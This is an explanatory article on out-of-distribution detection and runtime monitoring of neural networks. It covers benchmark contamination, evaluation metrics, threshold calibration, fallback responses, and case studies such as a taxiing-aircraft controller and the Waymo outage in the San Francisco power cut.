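Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked whether the OOD sets for ImageNet contain only unknown objects. They looked at 400 random pictures from each set and ignored unclear cases.

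| OOD set | Share of pictures with an object from a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, an image happens to contain a known object. For example, pictures of table knives often include a plate, and many of the "striped" texture images show zebras.

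The last four sets in the table are all part of the OpenOOD test for ImageNet. A perfect detector that scored the contaminated pictures exactly like other normal pictures would separate 58.4% of the pictures in SSB-hard perfectly and do no better than chance on the other 41.6%, for an AUROC of 0.584 + 0.208, or 0.79. Averaging that with a perfect 1.0 on NINCO, the clean set in the near-OOD group, gives 0.90. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is therefore probably better than the published scores suggest.

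By the same calculation, a perfect detector would score 0.945 on the far-OOD group, yet ASH and SCALE scored 0.957 and 0.965 with a ResNet-50. Estimates from 400 pictures are rough, but if these are about right, part of the two detectors' lead comes from giving high anomaly scores to pictures that do contain a known object.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example of how this penalises good networks. One picture shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, which the test counts as a missed anomaly. A weaker ResNet-50 was scored as detecting an anomaly because it failed to recognise the pole and had low confidence. When the researchers removed such pictures from Species, FPR@95 fell by 25.6% for the softmax score and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had also hidden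 part of the difference between the two methods.

Under their strict standard, a picture counts as normal if it contains a known object, even in the background. In another of their examples, a flying fox hangs in front of oranges and the transformer outputs "orange". An engineer who needs the main object identified would want an alarm for that picture.

To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every candidate picture and kept 5,879 in 64 classes. (*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.) Clean classes show where a detector fails. The best combination of network and detector that Bitterwolf's group tested, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of donuts. It tended to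 confuse them with sea lions, barn spiders and bagels, respectively. A similar network trained on 21,000 classes identified 92% of the fur seals correctly, so they are hard but not impossible to recognize.

They also assembled 17 simple tests, some new and some from earlier work, that use synthetic pictures. Examples include plain black, white or grey pictures, which a broken or covered camera could produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the pictures. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance, which do well on natural pictures, each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

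### Normal pictures that look different

The normal pictures in the standard test come from the same source as the training data, so the test cannot show how a detector responds to a covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* adds a "full-spectrum" test, in which the normal pictures also include damaged ImageNet pictures, drawings and other renderings of ImageNet classes, and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. Most detectors' near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10% on this test. The AUROC of the softmax score fell from 0.760 to 0.608, because many blurred or drawn dogs got anomaly scores as high as those of unknown animals.

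The developers count an alarm on a blurred picture of a dog as a mistake, since a person would still call it a dog. But the classifier got 54% of the wider set of normal pictures right, compared with 76% of the usual ones. By Guérin and colleagues' standard, an alarm would be right for the nearly half of the wider set that the classifier got wrong.

### Rankings that change with the setting

Detectors that lead on one dataset often do badly on another. ASH is among the best methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, but it does worse than the plain softmax score on near-OOD images when CIFAR-10 is the normal data. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports an AUROC of 0.753 for ASH in that test and 0.880 for softmax.

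In July 2026, De la Jara and colleagues studied this problem in detectors built on vision-language models, which need no training for a new task and are therefore easy to move from one task to another. The table shows the FPR@95 of four detectors, all using CLIP:

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 46% | 89% | 69% |
| MCM | 60% | 82% | 31% |
| Maximum similarity | 73% | 62% | 24% |
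| Mahalanobis | 97% | 38% | 0.2% |

The detectors rank in exactly the opposite order on CIFAR-100 and on digits from their order on ImageNet. Every detector accepted 89% or more of the anomalies on at least one of 17 normal datasets.

Changing the model has a similar effect. When De la Jara and colleagues replaced CLIP with two other vision-language models and changed nothing else, the best of five detectors changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. Near-ties cannot explain most of these changes, because the best detector was statistically clear in 33 of 39 combinations of setting and model. Adding classes can also change the ranking, since the maximum-similarity detector fell further behind MCM as the list of ImageNet classes grew. A company that updates its model or adds a product category may therefore need a different detector.

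The 13 settings are themselves benchmarks. Five of the seven changes occurred in settings that pair different normal data with the same ImageNet-based anomalies, which a satellite or factory camera would never photograph. The study is good evidence that rankings are unstable, but a satellite operator can't use it to choose a detector.

The choice of detector matters less when several signals are combined. The wrapper by De la Jara and colleagues, which requires an image to look normal in three respects, reduced the gap between the best and worst of the five detectors from 29.9 percentage points to 3.3. They developed it on smaller versions of the five tests that produced these figures, so the gap may be larger on other tests.

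### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, 100 of them anomalies, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 60%, close to what the box monitor achieved on near-OOD pictures with 100 or 200 known classes. The threshold accepts 95% of the 999,900 normal inputs, and the other 5% raise 49,995 false alarms. The detector catches 40 anomalies and misses 60, so there are about 1,250 false alarms for every correct one. If the inputs come from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, it produces a million in a little over nine hours, and the detector raises about three false alarms every two seconds.

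At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms, or nearly two a minute. How many anomalies it would still catch depends on how many have extreme scores, which the FPR@95 does not determine. Two invented detectors illustrate this. Under both, scores for normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Anomaly scores have a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 1 under detector A, and a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 3 under detector B.

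| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 5% | 40 | 49,995 | 0.08% |
| B | 0.61 | 5% | 40 | 49,995 | 0.08% |
| A | 0.84 | 0.1% | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| B | 0.61 | 0.1% | 23 | 1,000 | 2.2% |

Detector B has a much worse AUROC but catches almost six times as many anomalies at the stricter threshold. AUROC equals the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, so the range below 0.1% has only a thousandth of the weight. Most of detector A's AUROC advantage comes from thresholds at which a large share of normal inputs would trigger false alarms.

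The two detectors also show why engineers should check how a paper defines FPR@95. *OpenOOD v1.5*, like Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. Both detectors get 60% under the usual definition, but under this one Detector A still gets 60% while Detector B gets nearly 100%.

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that AUROC can mislead when one class is much more common than the other. Measures based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, account for how common anomalies are in the test, not in use. Anomalies make up 12% of the pictures when NINCO's 5,879 are combined with the 45,000 normal pictures in OpenOOD's ImageNet test, compared with 0.01% in the example.

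The usual test sets are also too small to measure very low false-alarm rates. If half the alarms in the example are to be correct, a detector that catches 50 anomalies can raise only 50 false alarms, a rate of 0.005%. At that rate, it would average about two false alarms on the 45,000 normal pictures used for ImageNet, and less than one on the 9,000 used for CIFAR-10.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) raises a related concern, that performance may depend heavily on the exact threshold. It proposes a measure called AUTC, which averages the areas under two curves that plot the false positive and false negative rates against the threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1, this works out as

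$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - (\text{mean anomaly score} - \text{mean normal score})\big)$$

A detector that gives every normal input a score of 0.48 and every anomaly 0.52 has a perfect AUROC, as does one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9, but the first has an AUTC of 0.48 and the second 0.10. A lower AUTC is better because a wider gap between the scores leaves more room for error in setting the threshold. However, an engineer can widen the gap by stretching the scores without changing their order, so a low AUTC is only reassuring if the gap also holds for new inputs.

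### Counting the errors avoided

Deployers usually care more about wrong answers than about novelty, as Guérin and colleagues argue. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out that the same AUROC formula can measure how well a score detects either one. The researcher only has to mark each test input by whether the classifier mislabelled it instead of by its source.

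Risk-coverage measures go a step further and include the classifier's own accuracy. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the formula

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, $R$ is the error rate among the answers.

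The ten pictures from the cat-and-dog table are an example, assuming the classifier labels all five cats and dogs correctly. The system answers the picture with the lowest anomaly score first, then adds the others in order of increasing score.

| Pictures answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 1 (the airplane) | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
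| 8 | 80% | 3 | 38% |
| 10 | 100% | 5 | 50% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks after each of the ten pictures, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains. Here it is 0.34, whereas answering in random order would give 0.50 on average, the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, also reports coverage at a target risk. If at most 25% of the cat-and-dog system's answers may be wrong, it can answer five of the ten pictures.

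The area gives great weight to confident errors. According to *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025), it is equivalent to multiplying each error by $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of inputs with lower confidence. An error at the 99th percentile of confidence counts 4.6 times, and one at the median 0.69 times. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) considers this weight excessive. Its alternative, AUGRC, divides the errors at each threshold by all the inputs instead of only the answered ones. For a classifier with accuracy $a$ whose errors the detector finds with an AUROC of $A_f$,

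$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-A_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

A classifier with 80% accuracy and an $A_f$ of 0.90 scores 0.036. One with 95% accuracy and an $A_f$ of 0.80 scores 0.011, which is better. AUROC alone would rank the less accurate classifier higher because its errors, though more numerous, are easier to detect.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two systems with equal accuracy, one has a better ROC curve everywhere if and only if it also has a better risk-coverage curve everywhere. The paper argues that coverage is still useful because it shows how many cases the system hands over, and handing cases over is usually expensive.

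Both areas share a weakness with AUROC, because they give equal weight to every coverage from 0% to 100%. A car that hands over half of its driving is of little use, so its makers need the risk at a coverage of perhaps 99.9%. They can find the best threshold by putting a cost on each outcome. If every alarm costs one unit for a person to check the input, every missed anomaly costs $C$ units, and a check always prevents the harm, then

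$$\text{total cost} = C \times \text{missed anomalies} + \text{alarms}$$

For detectors A and B, this gives the following totals:

| Choice | Total if $C$ = 1,000 | Total if $C$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A or B, 5% false alarms | 110,035 | 650,035 |
| A, 0.1% false alarms | 97,004 | 961,004 |
| B, 0.1% false alarms | 78,023 | 771,023 |

The threshold used to compute FPR@95 is worse than having no detector if missing an anomaly is as bad as 1,000 checks, but it is the best choice in the table if a miss is as bad as 10,000 checks. Scores that ignore how bad a miss is relative to a check can't show this difference.

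### When the alarm comes

A robot or car receives a stream of inputs, and an alarm is useful only if it comes early enough. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft trained by reinforcement learning to land. Each detector learned from 30 normal flights. The researchers then introduced one of nine anomalies at step 166 of a 500-step flight, using 20 flights per anomaly. They edited some anomalies, such as noisy or delayed sensor readings, into finished recordings. They applied others, such as a stuck engine, during the flight, which also changed the craft's later movements.

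The researchers compared the scores after the anomaly began with scores from normal flights at the same steps, because some detectors' scores rise towards the end of any flight. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.90 when they compared late steps with early ones, but only 0.54 with this correction, because it had mostly detected how much time had passed.

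The table gives the corrected AUROC for four of the detectors and their average number of steps from the start of the anomaly to the first alarm. If no alarm came, Mittag and colleagues recorded the maximum of 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 steps |
| Statistics over a moving window | 0.839 | 49 steps |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163 steps |
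| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 steps |

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a craft that they made move further than it should at every step. The prediction detector had the best AUROC, 0.927, but was the slowest to raise an alarm, taking 297 steps. The moving-window detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps. The prediction detector was slow because the researchers had set its threshold at the highest score in a set of normal flights, while most of the other detectors had lower thresholds, set at a high percentile of normal scores.

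The delays therefore can't be compared fairly, since a lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. A threshold at the 99th percentile would raise about five false alarms in every normal 500-step flight. For one kind of anomaly, the fastest detector had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, so its early alarms were probably luck. A fair test would set every detector to the same number of false alarms per hour and compare delays. The results also come from one simulated craft with one control program, so they are weak evidence of which detector would be fastest in a car.

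A car's braking distance limits how late a detector can raise an alarm. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop. If an unfamiliar object comes into view 60 metres ahead, the car can travel about 27 metres, or 1.3 seconds, before it must start braking. The detector has to raise the alarm within that time, so one that averages its scores over two seconds to suppress false alarms would be too slow, whatever its AUROC.

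### Tests for a particular deployment

The most informative test uses the exact network that engineers will deploy and begins with long recordings of normal use. These should include night, rain, a dirty lens and any other conditions the system is supposed to handle. Engineers set the detector's threshold using one part of the recordings and count false alarms on another. If 60,000 independent normal inputs raise no false alarms, the true rate is probably below 0.005%, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so the recordings need to contain many more than 60,000 frames to support the same conclusion.

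After fixing the threshold, engineers can test the detector on anomalies, leaving out one whole kind at a time, as in the test for retraining. With recordings of six kinds, such as fallen trees, loose animals and spilled cargo, they would choose the detector and its settings using five and test on the sixth. Leaving out random pictures would be much less informative, because they would still have tuned the detector on other fallen trees. Black frames and frozen images are easy to add. Engineers should repeat all of this after each change to the network or its list of classes, as De la Jara and colleagues recommend.

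For each kind of anomaly, testers should record how many wrong decisions the alarms would have prevented and how long the alarms took. The result for the worst kind matters more than the average, and it also allows a rough prediction. If future kinds of anomaly came at random from the same pool as the $n$ kinds in the test, the chance that the next one would be worse than all of them would be $1/(n+1)$, or 14% for six kinds and 1.5% for the 64 classes in NINCO. But Bitterwolf and colleagues did not choose their classes at random, because nobody can draw a random sample of all the inputs a network might receive, so the real chance could be much higher.

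## Whether an alarm makes the system safer

An alarm prevents harm only if the system responds in time and the response is safer than the answer it replaces. Suppose that a share $q$ of alarms concern inputs the network would get wrong, that a wrong answer does harm $H$ on average, and that the fail-safe response does harm $F$ whenever the system uses it. If the response always prevents the error, it is worthwhile when

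$$qH > F$$

If hitting an obstacle is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, a car should stop at every alarm as long as more than 2% of its alarms are correct. If stopping prevents only half of the collisions, more than 4% of the alarms have to be correct.

### Setting the threshold from normal data

Engineers rarely have a representative set of anomalies, so they often set the threshold from normal data alone. Conformal calibration is a method for doing this with a guarantee. The engineers collect $n$ normal runs that the detector has not trained on, score each one, and sort the scores. For a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where

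$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 19 runs and $\alpha = 10\%$, $k$ is 18. If a new normal run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability is 2/20, or 10%. This argument works for any detector and any distribution of scores.

The guarantee has limits even for false alarms. For $\alpha = 1\%$, $k$ would be 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the engineers would need at least 99 runs. The 10% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. About 8% of sets of 19 runs would give a true false-alarm rate above 20%. If the robot later moves to a darker building, the new runs will come from a different source, and the guarantee will no longer hold.

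The threshold is calculated without any anomalies, so the calculation cannot guarantee a limit on how many the detector misses. Ho and colleagues tested several anomaly scores for a robot that reads industrial gauges, using three thresholds for each. One score measured the error in predicting a compressed version of the next video frame. It detected 91% of anomalous videos with the threshold at the 90th percentile of calibration scores, 77% at the 95th, and none at the highest calibration score. The Mahalanobis distance detected every anomaly at all three thresholds, but they warn that it tended to overfit the calibration videos and could reject good readings that merely looked different.

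In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) calibrated two detectors for robot arms that set tables and sort objects. Both track the objects and learn only from successful demonstrations. At a nominal $\alpha$ of 5%, the detectors flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal time steps, and at 99%, 10% to 15%. These rates differ from $\alpha$ partly because the method aims to limit the share of normal episodes with at least one flagged step, rather than the share of steps flagged. Rolland and colleagues also left out the small-sample correction (the $+1$ in the formula), so they treat the level as approximate.

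Their results also depended heavily on the choice of $\alpha$. The detector that compares paths with the demonstrations worked best at 5% to 15%, whereas the one that predicts future positions became competitive only at 85% to 99%. Engineers with only normal data would have no reason to choose such a high value. They could still set a threshold, but they would need examples of failure to find out whether it worked well.

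### What the system can do after an alarm

The main responses differ in how much time they need and in what has to keep working when the network fails.

| Response | Time needed | What has to work without the failed network |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Very little | A user who can wait or get the answer elsewhere |
| Ask a person | Seconds to hours | A connection, a free person and the original input |
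| Switch to a simpler controller | One control step, plus room to recover | Sensors or rules that do not repeat the error |
| Stop | Braking time | Brakes and a safe place to stop |

A backup controller that steers by the failed network's estimate of the vehicle's position will repeat the network's mistake. A person asked for help can be misled in a similar way if they see only the network's summary of the scene.

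Ho and colleagues' robot chooses its response based on the kind of failure. If it recognizes a known failure, such as something hiding the gauge, it notes the gauge and returns after inspecting the others. If the picture is unfamiliar because it is distant and blurry, the robot zooms in and tries again. Each classification took about three minutes, mainly because the models ran on an external computer. That delay is usually acceptable for inspecting gauges, but it is too long for a system that must avoid pedestrians.

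A language model service can respond to an alarm by switching to another model. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it described classifiers that interrupt conversations if they detect dangerous material, particularly material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes flag harmless content, and it let users continue an interrupted conversation with Sonnet 4, an older model that it considered less risky in this area. The fallback model needs to be less capable of helping with a weapon, but it doesn't need to be better than the classifier at recognizing dangerous requests. After a false alarm, the user can still get an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

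### An aircraft that steers off the runway

*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) examines how alarms affect a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network called TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a short formula turns these estimates into a steering command.

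Gupta and colleagues labelled each image by whether the aircraft would leave the runway, not by whether TaxiNet's estimates were wrong. Let $l$ be the distance to the edge of the runway, negative once the aircraft has crossed it, and let $x(\tau)$ be the aircraft's state after $\tau$ seconds under TaxiNet's control. The label depends on the worst moment in the next eight seconds:

$$V = \min_{0 \le \tau \le 8} l\big(x(\tau)\big)$$

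If $V \le 0$, the image at the start of the path counts as an anomaly. Suppose an aircraft starts 3 metres inside the edge, drifts half a metre beyond it, and then steers back. $V$ is −0.5, so the first image is an anomaly, even if each of TaxiNet's estimates was only slightly wrong.

To find all such starting states, the researchers used a flight simulator to render the camera's view from about a million combinations of position and heading, and ran TaxiNet on each view. They repeated this for 12 conditions, combining three runways, two times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. They then drew 20,000 random states from each condition and trained a classifier, the detector, on the resulting 240,000 automatically labeled images.

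The labels often differed from labels based on TaxiNet's accuracy. In some states, TaxiNet made large errors but the aircraft stayed on the runway, while in others small errors built up until the aircraft left the runway. An ensemble of five TaxiNets did not solve the problem, because its members agreed on wrong estimates in some dangerous states and disagreed in some safe ones. If an alarm is raised whenever the network is wrong, as Guérin and colleagues would do, many of the alarms are unnecessary in a system that corrects itself.

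The researchers tested the detector at a new time of day on the three training runways, and at two new airports. It caught 90% to 97% of the anomalous images, depending on the airport and the cloud cover.

Each flagged image triggers a fallback that lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second. Normal control resumes as soon as an image passes the check. With the detector and fallback running, the system processed 25 images per second instead of 33, so each image took 40 milliseconds instead of 30. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft moves 20 centimetres between decisions instead of 15, which is a small drawback.

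The slow braking matters more. The aircraft needs 500 flagged images to stop, which takes 20 seconds at 25 images per second, and it travels 50 metres in that time. In one test condition, the share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway fell from 25.75% to 18.24%. More than two-thirds of the failures remained even though the detector caught over 90% of the anomalous images at that airport, so a stronger brake might have helped more than a better detector. If the calculation again covered only eight seconds, some of the improvement may also be failures delayed beyond that period, because the braking aircraft would have travelled 32 metres in that time instead of 40.

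The detector also poorly predicted the failures that occurred when yellow lines on one test runway confused TaxiNet. None of the training runways had such lines. The detector had learned to recognise other confusing markings without anyone pointing them out, because those were on the training runways. Labelling failures by their effect on the aircraft gives the detector a better target, but it still learns mainly from failures that engineers can produce in advance.

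### Landing aircraft and missed people

Monitors that use different information can catch problems that the others miss. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for their runway-finding network. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles, which could come from satellite navigation and motion sensors, are within the permitted range for a landing. The second compares four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third checks whether the network's internal values fall within the ranges seen in correct detections.

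They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. By their strict standard for locating a runway, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last column below can be calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angles | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
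| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors almost halved the number of errors that got through, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. The error rate among the remaining images was only slightly lower than before. The monitors removed 9.7 percentage points of errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 8.2. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many good images are not ready for safety-critical use.

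The first monitor, however, is meant to reject positions the system was not designed for, even where the network is right. The second monitor proved more useful when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image-property check rejected every image, while the box monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. The noise probably disturbed the internal values that the box monitor relies on, so the monitor failed along with the network. But the image-property check did poorly under a medium frosted-glass blur, when the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and the check caught errors on only 6.0%.

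Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor for a single dangerous error, an object detector that overlooks a person. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector had missed anyone in it. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a separate network that learned from unlabelled pictures. It maps both to lists of 64 numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

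$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\|e_1\|\,\|e_2\|}$$

Training raises $s$ for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones. Two random lists of 64 numbers, treated as vectors, are nearly always close to perpendicular, so if an unfamiliar image makes either list effectively random, $s$ will probably be low and the monitor will raise an alarm.

With its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the new monitor raised the share of people found in accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%. Three detectors trained only on safe images, including nearest neighbours and ViM, reached at most 65.5%. This supports the critics' view that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to errors on ordinary pictures. The new monitor had an advantage over these detectors because it trained on labelled failures. A simpler classifier trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features reached 69.1%.

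The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of picture. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, and on sketches ViM did better than the new monitor. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar pictures too, but its results table does not support this. An engineer who relied on the 84.5% would have a system that misses about two-thirds of the people in the unfamiliar pictures the monitor approves.

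The monitor only discards pictures and doesn't find any of the missed people. It probably discards crowded pictures most often, since one missed person makes the whole picture unsafe. Something else has to decide what the car or machine does next. The monitor also has to run DINO on every picture, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the resulting delay to future work.

### When the fallback causes harm

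On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they occasionally request confirmation from a remote worker. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

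According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), which is based on text messages that the *San Francisco Chronicle* obtained, the mayor wrote to Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m.

Some later figures are available only second-hand. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*, reports that robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, that workers had to move about 60 cars by hand, and that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

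Each request for confirmation may have been reasonable for the individual car, but too many cars asked at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each need one minute per request. They can handle 1,200 requests an hour, which is enough if the requests arrive at random. If 600 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits half an hour. A false-alarm rate measured on single cars cannot reveal this problem, because a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update triggers alarms across the whole fleet.

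Waymo said it set up the confirmation process during early deployment, when it presumably had far fewer cars. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Companies could also test the fallback by simulating a city in which every car requests help at once. They could program the cars to do something safe when nobody answers, such as leaving the intersection before stopping.

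Even a fallback that involves no person can go wrong if it relies on the system's incorrect assessment of what has just happened. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

Despite these problems, the robotaxis have significantly fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to Waymo data described in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). But crash statistics don't include harm to a patient in a delayed ambulance. To judge whether alarms make a system safer, engineers have to count harm to people outside the system as part of $F$.

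### Alarms as debugging data

An alarm can also help engineers repair the network. If the system saves the input, score, response and outcome each time, engineers can label the cases, group them by cause and retrain on them. Gupta and colleagues trained TaxiNet further on the failures they had found. In one test condition, the aircraft then stayed on the runway from some starting states that had previously led it off, though they call the result preliminary.

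*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, proposes a similar cycle for a medical assistant built on a model that handles both images and text. If a monitor finds the patient's data unfamiliar, a clinician makes the diagnosis, and the system saves the case as a new training example with that diagnosis as its label. A further check looks for corrupted data and for mistakes in the clinician's entries. The paper does not test this design.

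Retraining changes the network's features, so the old threshold may no longer be right. Suppose normal scores had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so that a threshold of 13.3 gave 5% false alarms. If retraining raises the mean to 12, the same threshold gives 26%. If it lowers the mean to 8, false alarms nearly disappear, but the detector may miss more anomalies. Engineers therefore have to recalibrate on normal data kept out of retraining, since a network often gives unusually low anomaly scores to inputs it has trained on. The taxiing detector needs even more work, because its labels describe what happens under one version of TaxiNet, so a new version requires new simulations, labels and a new detector.

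Thresholds can also become outdated when the network isn't retrained. Ho and colleagues mention three causes: changes in the environment, changes in operators' behaviour and worn hardware. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest recalibrating at regular intervals, but this is risky if the recent "normal" data contain anomalies that nobody noticed. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are such anomalies and have the highest scores. Engineers who want 5% false alarms set the threshold so that 50 inputs exceed it, but only 20 of those are really normal. The threshold is then too high, and the detector will miss more anomalies like the ones it has already missed.

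Missed anomalies also distort the log of alarms. Suppose two faults each cause 100 failures a month, and the detector catches 90% of the first fault's failures and 10% of the second's. The log then contains 90 cases of the first and 10 of the second, so the first appears nine times as common. If engineers completely repair the first fault, correct alarms fall from 100 a month to 10, but missed failures fall only from 100 to 90.

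A falling number of alarms is weak evidence that a system is getting safer, because monitors miss some failures. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend also storing records of normal operation so that engineers can study these missed failures. Engineers can find some of them through accidents, complaints and disagreements with other sensors. They can estimate how many others there are by labelling a random sample of inputs that raised no alarm. But if one such input in 10,000 is a failure, a sample of 10,000 will contain only one on average. Sampling more heavily from inputs just below the alarm threshold finds more failures for the same effort. Engineers can still estimate the total if they record the sampling rates, because a failure found among inputs sampled at a rate of 1 in 100 represents about 100 failures.

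### What the standards and the law ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that occur even when no part has failed, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also keep watching for new hazards once the vehicles are on the road. The standard does not prescribe a particular detector or detection rate.

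Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Providers must also prevent harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning in use and, where appropriate, protect systems against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. Like the ISO standard, Article 15 sets no numerical limit on missed anomalies or false alarms.

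These duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars and aircraft remain mostly under their own safety legislation, so Article 15 will not directly bind the makers of a robotaxi or an automatic landing system.
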